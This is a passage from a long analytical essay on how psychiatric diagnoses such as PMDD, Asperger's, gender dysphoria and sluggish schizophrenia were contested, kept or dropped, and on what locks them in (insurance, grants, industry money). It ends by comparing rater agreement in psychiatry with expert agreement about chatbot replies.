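While revising DSM-III in the mid-1980s, the APA considered adding "masochistic personality disorder", a diagnosis for people who repeatedly put themselves in situations that made them suffer and turned down help. Freud had popularized the idea that women were naturally masochistic. The psychologist Paula Caplan had just written a book against that idea and became a leading opponent of the proposal, according to Feminist Voices. She and others feared clinicians would apply the label to women whose husbands beat them. At a heated meeting that Spitzer chaired,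 women who opposed the diagnosis said they might sue the APA for violating women's civil rights. Time's *Battling over Masochism* reported that the APA would call the category "self-defeating personality disorder" instead.

The same critics objected to a diagnosis for women with severe mood symptoms before their periods, now called premenstrual dysphoric disorder (PMDD). The Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Psychiatry Changes Drawing Fire* (1986) reports that in August 1986 the council of the American Psychological Association urged the American Psychiatric Association (APA) to omit this diagnosis, self-defeating personality and a third category for sadistic personalities. The National Association of Social Workers added that the criteria for self-defeating personality described the temporary effects of battering or sexual assault, and that a husband's lawyer could use the label in a custody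 case. Paul Fink, who chaired the APA's review committee, replied that the argument was "on a hysterical level". He said that most of his own patients with self-defeating personality were men and that the criteria excluded anyone who had suffered abuse. That exclusion works only if the clinician knows about the abuse, which many victims hide.

The objections changed the text. *Self-defeating personality disorder and DSM-III-R*, by psychiatrists who developed the criteria, acknowledges that they rewrote some criteria to separate the disorder from normal reactions to victimisation. But the APA's own evidence for the diagnosis was weak. A national field trial in 1986 found that even specialists in personality disorders disagreed about whether the manual needed the diagnosis. The category also overlapped considerably with borderline and dependent personality disorders.

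In 1987 the APA put the disputed categories in an appendix for further research. One psychologist called this "sneaking them in the back door". In 1994 the APA left one of them, self-defeating personality disorder, out of DSM-IV entirely. Clinicians might misapply it to abused women, and a review had found too little evidence that it was valid or useful. Researchers who later assessed about 1,200 psychiatric patients found that those who met its criteria were no more impaired than the rest.

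PMDD stayed in the appendix until 2013, when it became a full diagnosis in DSM-5. To be diagnosed, a woman must have at least five symptoms, including a marked disturbance of mood, in the week before her period in most cycles. The symptoms must begin to improve within a few days after bleeding starts and be minimal or absent in the week after her period. The clinician is supposed to confirm the pattern from daily ratings over two cycles.

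Critics had good reason to worry that a woman who knows a study is about premenstrual moods may report what she expects to feel. In 1986, one opponent cited research in which that knowledge alone increased symptoms by 80 per cent. Sarah Gehlert, a social work researcher who worried that lawyers would use the diagnosis against mothers, designed a survey to avoid this bias. Her team asked 1,246 randomly recruited women to answer questions about their mood every day for two months. The form never mentioned menstruation, and the researchers used daily urine samples to work out where each woman was in her cycle. They found that 1.3 per cent met the criteria, as NPR's *Should Severe Premenstrual Symptoms Be A Mental Disorder?* reported. Gehlert still doubted whether the condition was a real disorder, because so little was known about its biology.

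Other estimates are somewhat higher. *Premenstrual dysphoric disorder* (2012), the expert review the APA relied on, gives 2 to 5 per cent. Reilly (2026), in *Premenstrual dysphoric disorder and exacerbation of affective and psychotic disorders*, gives a pooled figure of 3.2 per cent from studies that used daily charts. All these estimates are far below the share of women who have some premenstrual symptoms.

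Hartlage (2014), who had helped to write the expert review, answered opponents' six most common objections. Her replies on method and culture are good. Researchers had found PMDD in China, Japan, Korea and Taiwan, though often at lower rates, which is evidence against the claim that Western culture produces it. Her reply on discrimination is weaker. She argued that women's employment and political power had grown steadily while the idea of premenstrual illness spread, but women can gain overall while the few who are diagnosed are harmed. She also wrote that a small number of the APA's expert group had no research ties to drug companies and that their agreement should make the decision more credible, but this concedes that most members did have such ties.

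Eli Lilly had a large commercial interest in PMDD. Its patent on the antidepressant Prozac was about to expire when American regulators approved the same drug for PMDD in 2000. Lilly coloured it pink, named it Sarafem and charged $10 for a pill that cost 25 cents as a generic. The American regulators later made the company withdraw a television advertisement that showed a woman struggling with a shopping trolley, because it trivialised the disorder. European regulators at first rejected PMDD as a use for the drug, saying PMDD was "not a well-established disease entity in Europe", but they changed their minds in 2010.

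Of all the cases here, PMDD and self-defeating personality disorder come closest to a controlled comparison, since the same people attacked both diagnoses for similar reasons and the APA put both in the same appendix. PMDD's supporters made a testable claim, that symptoms follow the menstrual cycle. Nobody had a comparable test for a self-defeating personality. But PMDD also had the backing of a drug maker and of patients who wanted it recognised. One patient, Megan Olney, had met doctors who doubted that her moods were connected to her period, and told NPR that having a name for her condition made her feel less alone. Self-defeating personality disorder had no such backing, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in outcome came from the evidence.

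Even good evidence that symptoms follow the menstrual cycle doesn't settle whether PMDD is a psychiatric condition. ICD-11 lists it mainly among diseases of the genitourinary system and cross-lists it under depressive disorders.

### Asperger's disorder

The APA introduced Asperger's disorder in 1994 for people who had the social difficulties and narrow interests of autism without a significant delay in language or general cognition. In 2013 it merged Asperger's disorder, autistic disorder and a catch-all category called PDD-NOS into a single diagnosis, autism spectrum disorder.

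The best argument for merging autism and Asperger's was that clinicians could not distinguish them consistently. Catherine Lord, a psychologist on the group that revised the criteria, said in the Child Mind Institute's *Why Combine Autism and Asperger's?* that a child's label depended partly on the clinic and, at a couple of sites, on the parents' class. Children of upper-middle-class parents at those sites were diagnosed with Asperger's, while similar children of less educated parents were diagnosed with PDD-NOS.

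Autistic people campaigned both for and against a single autism diagnosis. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, whose president was Ari Ne'eman, favoured it, partly because it might give people with the Asperger's label better access to services. *Lobbying Autism's Diagnostic Revision in the DSM-5*, by Ne'eman and his colleague Kapp, describes their strategy. They met researchers and worked on the wording of the criteria, and Ne'eman became a listed adviser, according to The Transmitter. Kapp and Ne'eman argue that the process was political despite its scientific reviews, and quote one of its representatives, who acknowledged, "This is not science – this is a committee".

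Michael John Carley, who led GRASP, an organisation for people on the autism spectrum, started a petition against the new criteria that gained 8,974 supporters. In *Don't Reduce the Criteria for an Autism Spectrum Condition in the DSM-5*, he warned that children and adults would lose services, and that people needed to know their differences came from "wiring, and not personal defect". The Asperger's Association of New England's petition, *Improve DSM-5 diagnostic criteria for autism*, gathered another 5,362 supporters. Many of the association's members had spent years getting Asperger's recognised. According to Psychiatric News' *DSM-5 Work Groups Assess Thousands of Comments*, the working group received nearly 2,000 comments on the APA's website, more than any other group, and many opposed the merger.

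Part of this dispute was about how many people would lose their diagnosis. In January 2012 researchers at Yale reported that many would, as Disability Scoop's *DSM Committee Standing Firm On Autism Changes* recounts. They had applied the draft criteria to case records from the early 1990s, which clinicians had not collected with those criteria in mind. The working group replied with field trials in which almost all current patients qualified for the new diagnosis, according to Contemporary Pediatrics, and kept its proposal. The APA also added a note that people with a well-established older diagnosis should receive the new one.

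No field trial could settle whether people should keep the name Asperger's. Someone who had built friendships and an understanding of himself around having Asperger's lost something when the official category was removed, even if he kept all his services. Ne'eman thought the shared identity of autistic people mattered more, but in 2013 he also called DSM-5 "a deeply imperfect document" and asked for more community input next time. Gamlin (2017), in *When Asperger's Disorder Came Out*, notes that, unlike in the 1973 decision on homosexuality, the APA reclassified people with Asperger's but still regarded them as having a disorder.

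### Depression and grief after a death

Under DSM-IV, clinicians did not normally diagnose major depression in the first two months after a loved one's death. This "bereavement exclusion" had exceptions for severe signs such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or a morbid sense of worthlessness. The APA removed the exclusion in 2013. Clinicians can now diagnose depression in a recent widow who has had enough symptoms for two weeks, although under a note in the manual they should consider her history and how her culture expresses grief.

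Researchers led this change. The psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler and his colleagues had found that depression after a death closely resembled depression after other losses. Clinicians could already diagnose depression after a divorce, so he and his allies saw no reason to rule out the diagnosis after a death. They also worried that the exclusion kept ill people from treatment.

Jerome Wakefield, Michael First and others agreed that depression after a death resembles depression after other losses, but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that if mild, short-lived depression after a death was normal sadness, so was the same state after a divorce, and the APA should extend the exclusion to other losses. Both sides could cite the similarity because it shows only that the two cases should be classified alike, not whether they should be classified as illness. Allen Frances, who had chaired the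 DSM-IV task force, warned that removing the exclusion would turn normal mourners into patients.

Meanwhile, Holly Prigerson and other grief researchers were campaigning for a separate grief diagnosis. The APA put a version of it in DSM-5's section for further study in 2013 and adopted prolonged grief disorder in 2022, after the WHO had included it in ICD-11. The APA had removed the bereavement exclusion from its criteria for depression nine years before it adopted the new disorder. The two decisions are consistent if depression and prolonged grief are different conditions, as Prigerson's research suggests. Neither decision followed from a mass movement of bereaved people, and critics of both had to rely mainly on journals and the press.

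### Gender identity disorder and its successors

DSM-III introduced "transsexualism" for adults and "gender identity disorder of childhood" in 1980. Feminists within the APA had criticised drafts of the childhood diagnosis. According to *Homosexuality in the DSM* (Hectors, 2023), they argued that a girl might reasonably want to be a boy in a society that gave men more power, and that the draft treated parents who tried to raise children without stereotypes as a problem. The published version dropped the references to stereotypes and excluded girls who wanted only the advantages of being male.

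Hectors argues that the APA had "recycled" homosexuality into the new category. Richard Green had followed a group of boys with the diagnosis and found that 75 per cent grew up with bisexual or homosexual desires. That correlation alone would not prove her claim, but Hectors also cites research from the period in which psychiatrists openly hoped to prevent homosexuality by treating feminine boys. So at least some of those who studied the condition had the aim she attributes to the diagnosis. Some critics of medical transition for minors now use findings like Green's to argue that doctors may be giving hormones to children who would otherwise grow up gay.

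The APA combined the diagnoses as "gender identity disorder" in 1994 and replaced that in 2013 with "gender dysphoria", which requires clinically significant distress or impairment. A transgender person without either no longer has a disorder under the DSM. The WHO went further after pressure from transgender organisations in many countries, and in ICD-11 it moved the diagnosis from the chapter on mental disorders to one on sexual health. It renamed the diagnosis "gender incongruence", defined as a marked and persistent mismatch between a person's experienced gender and assigned sex, and did not require distress. Some of the evidence came from a 2016 study by Rebeca Robles and colleagues, who interviewed 250 transgender adults in Mexico City and found that rejection and violence predicted distress and impairment better than the incongruence did.

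Supporters of full removal say that a healthy variation needs no entry anywhere. They argue that even in a chapter on sexual health, the label does harm because others can use it against transgender people, and that it gives doctors the power to decide who is really transgender. Their argument is strongest for young children. ICD-11 has a category for them, but doctors do not offer hormones or surgery before puberty, so the label cannot be justified as a way to get medical treatment.

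For transgender adults who want medical treatment, a diagnostic code has practical value. Psychiatric Times' *Now Is the Time for Transgender Individuals* (2023), a column by a psychiatrist who once ran a clinic for transgender patients, recommends following Denmark, which dropped the psychiatric classification. But the columnist would keep a general medical diagnosis that insurance covers, because many transgender people need a doctor's help to change their bodies. Gay people needed no such help, so they did not lose access to care when their diagnosis was removed in 1973. Those accused of inconsistency for keeping a code for something they don't consider a disorder usually point to pregnancy, which has codes and medical care but is not a disease.

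Critics think these changes went too far. Paul McHugh, a former head of psychiatry at Johns Hopkins Hospital, argued in 2014 that a transgender person's belief about his or her sex is itself the disorder, and compared it to an anorexic's belief that she is fat. Others have a narrower concern. They fear that clinicians will look less carefully for depression, autism or trauma in adolescents if distress is no longer part of the definition. Hilary Cass's review for England's National Health Service (2024) found the evidence for puberty blockers and hormones in adolescents to be weak, and recommended a broad assessment of each young person.

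Cass's findings are about treatment, so someone could accept all of them and still think that gender incongruence is not a mental disorder. McHugh's comparison with anorexia raises the deeper disagreement about whether it is one. An anorexic is wrong about her weight, which anyone can measure, and may starve to death. A transgender woman usually knows what her body is like, and her claim is about how she should live and how others should regard her. Whether that claim is mistaken depends on what one thinks gender is, so clinical data alone cannot settle it.

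### Sluggish schizophrenia and drapetomania

Critics in all of these disputes could publish and organise, but Soviet psychiatrists worked under a government that punished dissent. Andrei Snezhnevsky, the leading psychiatrist in Moscow, taught that schizophrenia could develop so slowly that the patient never became obviously psychotic. The signs of this "sluggish schizophrenia" could include stubbornness, conflict with authority and "reformist delusions", so a persistent critic of the government fitted the description. Natalya Gorbanevskaya, a poet who had protested in Red Square against the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, received the diagnosis and spent about two years in detention, partly in a psychiatric prison hospital. The diagnosis let the state hold people without an open trial and dismiss their opinions as symptoms.

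Most people with the diagnosis were not dissidents, and dictatorships were not the only places where psychiatrists defined schizophrenia broadly. When the WHO compared nine countries in the early 1970s, psychiatrists in Washington also diagnosed it more readily than most of their colleagues elsewhere. The vague definition became dangerous because the security police could send people for assessment, and a psychiatrist who disagreed risked his career or his freedom.

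Correction therefore had to come largely from abroad. In 1971 the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky smuggled psychiatric reports on political prisoners to the West. The World Psychiatric Association condemned the practice in 1977, and the Soviet psychiatric society resigned in 1983, expecting to be expelled. It returned in 1989, after its delegates acknowledged that psychiatrists had committed abuses for political reasons. By then Mikhail Gorbachev's government was releasing dissidents anyway, so foreign pressure only partly explains the change.

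Writers often mention drapetomania alongside the Soviet case. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana physician, gave this name to a supposed disease that made enslaved people run away, and he recommended whipping to prevent it. He was clearly presenting obedience as health. But no official classification ever listed the disease, Northern writers mocked it, and at least one Southern doctor criticised it in print. The case is much better evidence of what a physician could publish in a slave society than of how a norm becomes established in a manual.

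### Advocacy, science and politics as causes

Advocates had the most influence over when a committee took up a question. Spitzer had no plans to include a war neurosis until Shatan's group lobbied him, and he had not questioned the diagnosis of homosexuality until he met Gold. But pressure alone does not predict the result. Autistic campaigners lobbied on both sides, and those who won wanted what the committee already favoured. Evidence had the most effect where the dispute included a claim that could be disproved, such as one about the timing of premenstrual symptoms. Research on whether lasting grief or a transgender identity is an illness narrowed the disagreement, but committees still had to make a choice about values.

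| Diagnosis | Who pressed for change | Main evidence | Who decided, and the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD | Veterans and antiwar psychiatrists | Clinical studies; veterans' and survivors' testimony | APA added it in 1980 and later redefined trauma |
| Self-defeating personality disorder | Feminist psychologists and social workers, against | Weak field trial; overlap with other disorders | APA put it in an appendix in 1987 and dropped it in 1994 |
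| PMDD | Feminists against; researchers and some patients for | Daily symptom charts; drug trials | APA made it a full diagnosis in 2013 |
| Asperger's disorder | Autistic people on both sides | Inconsistent labelling between clinics | APA merged it into autism in 2013 |
| Bereavement exclusion | Researchers on both sides | Similarity between bereavement and other losses | APA removed it in 2013 |
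| Prolonged grief disorder | Grief researchers | Follow-up studies; therapy trials | WHO added it in 2019, APA in 2022 |
| Gender identity disorder | Transgender groups and clinicians | Studies of distress and rejection | APA redefined it in 2013; WHO moved it out of mental disorders in 2019 |
| Sluggish schizophrenia | Dissidents and foreign psychiatrists, against | Smuggled case reports | Soviet psychiatrists admitted abuses in 1989 |

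Advocacy has added diagnoses as well as removed them, so it is not simply a defence against over-diagnosis. One current proposal concerns postpartum psychosis, a severe illness that can begin within days or weeks of giving birth. DSM-5-TR has no separate entry for it, and clinicians instead note the timing when they diagnose a mood disorder or a brief psychosis. In *Should Postpartum Psychosis Be Included in the DSM?*, Mirhom (October 2026) urged psychiatrists to consider campaigning for a separate entry. He wrote after renewed attention to Lindsay Clancy, a Massachusetts woman whom the state prosecuted over the 2023 deaths of her three children. He cites the illness's distinctive course, a growing body of research and the existence of specialist training. The first two are relevant to whether it is a distinct condition, but the training shows only that clinicians find the subject worth studying,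 which they could do under the present labels. Hardly anyone disputes that these women are ill, so the disagreement over norms is much smaller here than in most of the other cases.

A second caution is that people remember the challenges that succeeded, and a list of only those makes every challenge look right. In the 2000s, members of "pro-ana" websites described anorexia as a way of life and resented doctors who called it an illness. They had first-hand experience and complained of stigma, as gay activists had, but anorexia kills a substantial number of the people who have it. *The Ethical Boundaries of Patient and Advocate Influence on DSM-5* (2013) discusses a harder example. B4U-ACT, a group that speaks for adults attracted to minors, objected when the APA considered widening the diagnosis of pedophilia. Several forensic psychiatrists opposed the same proposal on scientific grounds,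 and the APA did not adopt it. Few people would accept B4U-ACT's testimony as decisive, but the objection was not wrong just because the group was unpopular.

It is fairer to judge people by what they could have known at the time. By 1973 psychiatrists had been able to read Hooker's results for sixteen years. The opponents of PMDD in 1986 had a reasonable complaint, because many early studies had told the women taking part what was being studied. Gehlert's 2009 survey addressed much of that complaint. The opponents were right to demand better evidence, even though the later evidence went largely against them.

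## What keeps a doubtful diagnosis in use

Psychiatrists sometimes keep using a diagnosis they no longer believe in. In the 1990s the anthropologist Allan Young observed that they increasingly spoke in DSM terms to one another and to their accounting departments, though they often doubted the categories (cited in Bowker and Star, *Sorting Things Out*, 1999).

A residual diagnosis such as ego-dystonic homosexuality entered the manual as a compromise between opponents. But many doubtful categories last because other people have come to depend on them. An insurer, a grant committee or a patient may need a category to stay in the manual without having any view on whether it describes a real illness.

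### Insurance and disability rules

American insurers generally expect a recognised diagnosis before they pay for therapy. Diagnoses also influence who counts as disabled and which children get help at school, as Hyman notes in *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (2010). If a clinician refuses to use a category they think is badly drawn, the patient may have to pay for therapy themselves.

Bowker and Star report that the DSM's approach is deeply at odds with psychoanalysts' theories, but psychoanalysts have to use its terms to get paid, and they came to use the same terms as shorthand among themselves. One academic told Bowker and Star how she and her long-term analyst filled in her insurance forms. Every year they discussed which diagnosis to give, since it had to sound serious and long-lasting but be harmless if it leaked. They settled on obsessive-compulsive because, she joked, no academic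 would ever be penalised for that. Her insurer presumably recorded one more case of the disorder, and anyone who later counted the claims would have found the diagnosis in wide use.

Bowker and Star call a classification of this kind infrastructure, meaning a system that other work depends on, like plumbing or the electricity grid. People rarely notice infrastructure until it breaks down or somebody objects to it. A classification becomes infrastructure as organisations write it into their forms, software and contracts. Each new system inherits "the inertia of the installed base", so changing a category later means changing the forms, software and contracts too. By then few people remember why the category looks as it does. The original ICD, for example, had about 200 diseases because no more would fit on the large census sheets of the time.

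The two authors add that a classification can shape the evidence that makes it look true. If clinics record only physical signs and offer only physical treatments, schizophrenia can only appear to be a chemical imbalance in the brain, because nobody is collecting evidence of anything else. They probably overstate this when they write that it becomes impossible to think otherwise, since plenty of people did. They also say that large classifications are "never locked in for all time", because they involve too many people and things for anyone to control. Their account is most convincing on why categories are hard to change, but that difficulty protects a bad category as much as a good one.

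### Research grants, trials and drug approval

Steven Hyman directed the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the US government's funder of mental illness research, from 1996 to 2001. He found that grant review committees almost always required researchers to use DSM criteria, and journal editors generally did too. Hyman called the result an "epistemic prison" because most investigators understood that the categories were provisional, but in practice the DSM "controlled the research questions they could ask, and perhaps, even imagine".

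Hyman blamed reification, the mistake of treating a working category as a natural kind, which exists whether or not anyone classifies it. His best example is schizophrenia. By the late 1990s, drugs could reduce patients' hallucinations and delusions, but many patients remained badly disabled, in large part by poor working memory and trouble controlling their thoughts. Researchers already had some useful leads for treating these problems, and Hyman wondered why drug companies were doing so little to follow them up.

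The DSM-IV criteria for schizophrenia rested on older ideas of the illness and did not mention cognitive symptoms. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, took the criteria to be the scientific consensus. It therefore held that it could not, by itself, accept cognitive symptoms as something a company could seek approval to treat. The NIMH, the FDA, academics and companies had to hold a series of special meetings to find a way round this, and by 2005 a workshop had published advice on designing trials of treatments for these symptoms. The delay came from the omission of symptoms that researchers already knew existed and mattered.

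Genetic research had a similar problem. Hyman was baffled to learn that the NIMH had funded many teams to collect only enough information about each patient to assign a DSM diagnosis. If the categories did not match anything in the genome, nobody could sort the patients differently. He admits that the genetic methods of the 1990s were inadequate anyway, so those studies might have failed even with better categories.

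The way the DSM defines disorders makes the difficulty worse. A diagnosis of major depression requires five of nine symptoms, so two patients with the diagnosis may share only one. A trial that enrols both is testing one drug on two rather different conditions. *Application of the research domain criteria in early-phase clinical development*, a 2026 paper, says such mixed groups make it harder to detect that a treatment works, though it also calls the diagnostic categories indispensable for care.

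Grant rules come closer to lock-in than insurance rules do. Researchers can still study whether a category is sound when insurers require its code, but this is harder when a grant committee requires every study to use the category. Over the years, the literature fills with studies that assume the category is sound. A later committee that wants to redraw the criteria then has to accept that much of this research no longer quite applies.

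### Statistics that must stay comparable

Health officials who want to know whether a disease has become more common need the same definition at the start and end of the period, which gives them a reason to leave a poor definition alone. In *The History of Information Infrastructures*, Bowker (1996) quotes the preface to the fifth ICD, from 1938. The conference that revised it had given up many possible improvements to keep statistics comparable and disrupt clerks' working habits as little as possible. Decades later, the Scandinavian countries' joint committee on medical statistics delayed adopting the ninth ICD for several years because it judged that switching was not worthwhile.

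In 1938 the ICD was still mainly a list of causes of death, so the preface is evidence about how statisticians behave in general, not about any psychiatric category. If anything, the pressure is likely to be stronger in psychiatry, where no laboratory test can show that two definitions pick out the same patients. DSM-III required six months of continuous illness for schizophrenia, while the tenth ICD required one month of a cardinal symptom. Hyman says there was no empirical basis for choosing six months. Yet a country that switched from one rule to the other would see its figures change without anyone becoming more or less ill.

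Bowker also reported that officials destroyed the records of their negotiations each time a new ICD came out, because they thought only the agreed result was of scientific interest. He and Star later wrote that the WHO had kept some records and that participants had others in their filing cabinets. Someone who suspects that a category began as a bargain may therefore have trouble proving it.

### Training and examinations

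Trainees in psychiatry and psychology learn the DSM's categories, and many memorise the criteria for certification examinations. Hyman mentions this only briefly and does not measure its effect, but it could help keep doubtful diagnoses in use. The next decade's examiners and grant reviewers come from these trainees, and people who have learned to sort patients one way tend to find other ways unnatural.

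The manual itself warns against taking it too literally. The 2000 edition cautioned that listing pathological gambling or pedophilia did not mean that the condition met legal criteria for a mental disease. Hyman doubts that such warnings do much good, if people read them at all. Lawyers and insurers may argue about whether gambling is a "real" disorder, but they are much less likely to ask the more basic question of whether pathological gamblers form a distinct class of people.

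### Patients who live with the diagnosis

People also respond to what doctors call them. A classification can change the people it describes so that they no longer fit it, and experts then have to change the classification. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this the "looping effect". His main example in *Making Up People*, an essay in the London Review of Books, is multiple personality, in which one person seems to have several selves.

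Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality disorder. More and more unhappy people then developed the expected symptoms, which at first meant two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists came to treat the larger numbers as part of the disorder, and therapists began to draw out more personalities as part of the treatment. Therapists also taught that sexual abuse in early childhood was the cause, and patients who had learned this recovered memories of abuse. Television talk shows spread the idea, and therapists could attend weekend courses in it. In 1986 Ian Hacking wrote that people with split personalities could never have their own bars, as gay people did, but in 1991 he visited one. Psychiatrists later renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder and stopped expecting patients to show many fully developed personalities,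 and patients no longer did so.

One doctor in Ontario resisted the diagnosis. When patients told him they had multiple personalities, he asked to see their health insurance card and said he was treating the person named on it. Hacking thought a patient who accepted this would probably become a very different kind of person than she would have with a therapist who believed in the diagnosis.

Hacking claimed that people could live as someone with multiple personality in 1985 but not in 1955, because in 1955 there was no such role to understand oneself by. He did not say that the patients were faking, and he thought arguments over whether the condition was "real" were pointless. A psychiatrist testing the diagnosis in 1985 would have found thousands of patients who fitted it, partly because they had learned how from the diagnosis itself, so evidence from patients who know a category well is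 weaker than it looks.

Hacking admitted that multiple personality is an easy case because it came and went so quickly, and autism is a harder one. He thought it absurd to say that autism did not exist before Leo Kanner named it in 1943. But he argued that "high-functioning" autism became a way for people to understand themselves only in the later twentieth century, after some children with the diagnosis had grown up and other adults had recognised themselves in them. School systems then used the criteria to assign children to special services, which gave families a practical stake in who qualified. The petitioners who wanted to keep the Asperger's diagnosis had good reasons of this kind, but those reasons were not evidence that Asperger's was a separate condition.

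### Drug company money

Drug companies also benefit from some diagnostic categories. According to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, the DSM is central to getting new psychiatric drugs approved and extending their patents. Eli Lilly, for example, sold a pink version of Prozac for premenstrual dysphoric disorder. Critics have therefore asked how many of the manual's writers take money from the industry.

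*A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry* (Cosgrove and Krimsky, 2012) found that 69 per cent of the task force overseeing DSM-5 reported ties to drug companies, up from 57 per cent for DSM-IV. Part of the rise may come from better reporting, because the APA had not required disclosures for the earlier edition. Ties were especially common on panels for disorders usually treated first with drugs. They involved 67 per cent of the 12 people on the mood disorders panel, 83 per cent of the 12 on psychotic disorders and all seven on sleep disorders. The APA allowed members to receive up to $10,000 a year from industry and to hold up to $50,000 in drug company shares. It did not ask them to disclose the amounts, and it exempted unrestricted research grants altogether.

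Davis, Diianni and colleagues looked up the contributors to DSM-5-TR, the 2022 revision, in a federal database of payments to physicians (*Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR*, 2024). Of the 168 contributors, 92 were American physicians and so could appear in the database. Between 2016 and 2019, 55 of those 92 (60 per cent) received a total of $14.2 million.

The total averages about $258,000 per recipient, but individual sums ranged from just under $14 to $2.7 million. The Transmitter's *Physicians who oversaw diagnostic manual's revision had pharma funding* reports that companies labelled 70.6 per cent of the money as research funding, and that $8.4 million went to the 12 people responsible for the chapter on movement disorders caused by medication. An oncologist who studies such payments suspected that many of the others had received no more than a free meal. Payments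 for services such as speaking at events were smaller but more troubling. The Hospitalist reports that 19 contributors shared $1.8 million for such services, and medical ethicists regard paid speakers as close to salespeople.

Conflicts of interest are common across medicine, not only in psychiatry. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, a 2026 review, reports that across 37 studies, 45 per cent of medical guideline authors had at least one conflict, with a range of 6 to 100 per cent. The DSM-5-TR figure is above that average, though the studies may not have counted conflicts in the same way.

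These numbers do not show that a payment changed a diagnosis. Lisa Cosgrove, who led the research on both editions, says she is worried about implicit bias and is not accusing anyone of conscious wrongdoing. William Narrow, the research director of DSM-5, worked with all its panels and saw no decision made to benefit the industry. The pattern of ties has an innocent explanation as well as a suspicious one, since companies hire specialists in conditions treated with drugs to run their drug trials. The evidence of bias is better for the trials themselves. The 2026 review cites an analysis of 132 studies in which the odds of a positive result were 3.57 times as high when there was a financial tie. That association makes it reasonable to worry about panels, but choosing diagnostic criteria is a different task from running a trial.

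The APA could have made it easier to judge whether industry money affected DSM-5-TR. It told reporters that nobody with decision-making power over the manual could have more than $5,000 in industry income, and that a committee had reviewed everyone's disclosures. But it did not publish those disclosures, although it had for DSM-5. Cosgrove points out that without transcripts of meetings or published reasons, outsiders cannot tell what effect the money had. Even publishing the disclosures might not have been enough. *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012), an editorial in PLoS Medicine, cites research suggesting that disclosure can make bias worse.

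Allen Frances, who ran the DSM-IV task force, considers money a smaller problem than experts' attachment to their diagnoses. He told The Hospitalist that people who spend their careers on a diagnosis will always favour expanding it. He seems right, since attachment can also explain support for diagnoses that no company sells a drug for. For example, the psychoanalysts who defended the diagnosis of homosexuality had built their careers on treating it.

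### Research outside the categories

Thomas Insel, a later director of the NIMH, tried to free research from the DSM. The institute's Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) encourage scientists to start from traits and abilities such as fear, memory or the response to reward, and to look for their biological basis. A conventional study might compare people who have a diagnosis of depression with people who don't. An RDoC study might measure how strongly the brain responds to rewards in everyone who comes to a clinic, whatever their diagnosis, and see which other problems occur alongside a weak response.

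In April 2013, weeks before DSM-5 came out, Insel announced that the NIMH would be "re-orienting its research away from DSM categories". In the post, *Transforming Diagnosis* (The Health Care Blog, 2013), he asked readers to imagine that doctors had rejected the electrocardiogram because many patients with chest pain had normal readings. He argued that psychiatrists had done something similar for decades by rejecting biological measures that didn't match DSM categories. The comparison is good, but it depends on finding measures that are useful even though they don't match those categories. Cardiologists kept the electrocardiogram because it helped them tell which patients had heart trouble.

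The announcement sounded like a split between NIMH and the APA, and within weeks Insel and the APA's president-elect, Jeffrey Lieberman, issued a joint statement to calm things down. They said the new research would take years to change diagnosis and treatment (Dx Revision Watch, *NIMH Director issues joint statement with APA President-elect*, 2013).

Insel did change what the institute paid for. *Research Domain Criteria in NIMH Grants Characterized Using Large Language Models*, an analysis of grants from 2003 to 2023, found that the share dealing with RDoC topics grew, as did the share cutting across diagnoses. But grants in some of these areas, including reward and social behaviour, were associated with fewer publications. Counting papers is a crude test, as noted in the analysis, and research that starts without ready-made categories may take longer.

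Clinical practice has hardly changed. Psychiatry at the Margins' *RDoC more than a decade later* reports that RDoC's leaders now describe it as an experimental framework and accept that existing criteria remain the standard for patient care. In 2026 an APA committee planning the next DSM conceded that the DSM's categories are not natural kinds, which was much of Hyman's point. But according to Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026), a subcommittee also reported that no biological markers were accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis, except, recently, those for Alzheimer's disease. Insel could change the rules for grants, but he had no authority over insurers, examiners or courts, and no ready replacement for the DSM to offer them.

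### The case for keeping categories stable

Some of this inertia is useful. In the early 1970s schizophrenia seemed to be about twice as common in the United States as in Britain, largely because psychiatrists in the two countries diagnosed it differently. The difference mattered to patients once lithium became available, because lithium works for bipolar disorder but not for schizophrenia. Shared criteria gave doctors a better chance of choosing the right drug, but if the criteria changed every year, doctors would soon stop using the same ones.

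Other users also need diagnoses to stay stable. An introduction to Hyman's *Diagnosing the DSM* (2011) lists schools, courts and insurers among those who rely on the manual's common language. A family that has fought for a child's place in a special programme should not have to fight again because a committee has reworded a criterion. Two defendants with the same symptoms should not get different expert testimony because the manual changed between their trials. Researchers who follow patients for twenty years need consistent criteria to know which group their results describe.

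Hyman took this seriously despite his talk of prisons. He was a member of the DSM-5 task force and chaired the group advising the WHO on the mental disorders chapter of the ICD. He did not want to replace "old flawed guesses with new guesses", so he recommended leaving individual criteria alone unless they contained a clear error or a well-tested scale was ready to replace them. In the meantime, the manual could regroup related disorders and print new scales beside the old criteria, so that researchers could explore alternatives while clinicians continued much as before.

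The argument for stability applies to any category that people use, so it is not always enough to justify keeping one. The Defense Department relied on the diagnosis of homosexuality when it refused security clearances, and that reliance was no reason to keep the diagnosis. The argument also does not support keeping a category that almost nobody uses, such as ego-dystonic homosexuality in the ICD by 2014. When people depend on a category, a committee can often protect them without keeping it, as the APA tried to do for people who already had an Asperger's diagnosis.

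## What agreement between raters does and does not show

Shared criteria help patients only if clinicians apply them in the same way. In the 1960s psychiatrists often did not, and the APA rewrote the DSM largely to correct this. How far it succeeded is still disputed, but the effort encouraged people to treat agreement between clinicians as a sign that the diagnoses themselves were sound. AI developers now publish figures on how often experts agree about a chatbot's replies to distressed users, and it is easy to make the same mistake of treating that agreement as a sign that the experts' judgments are sound.

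### Eight patients on videotape

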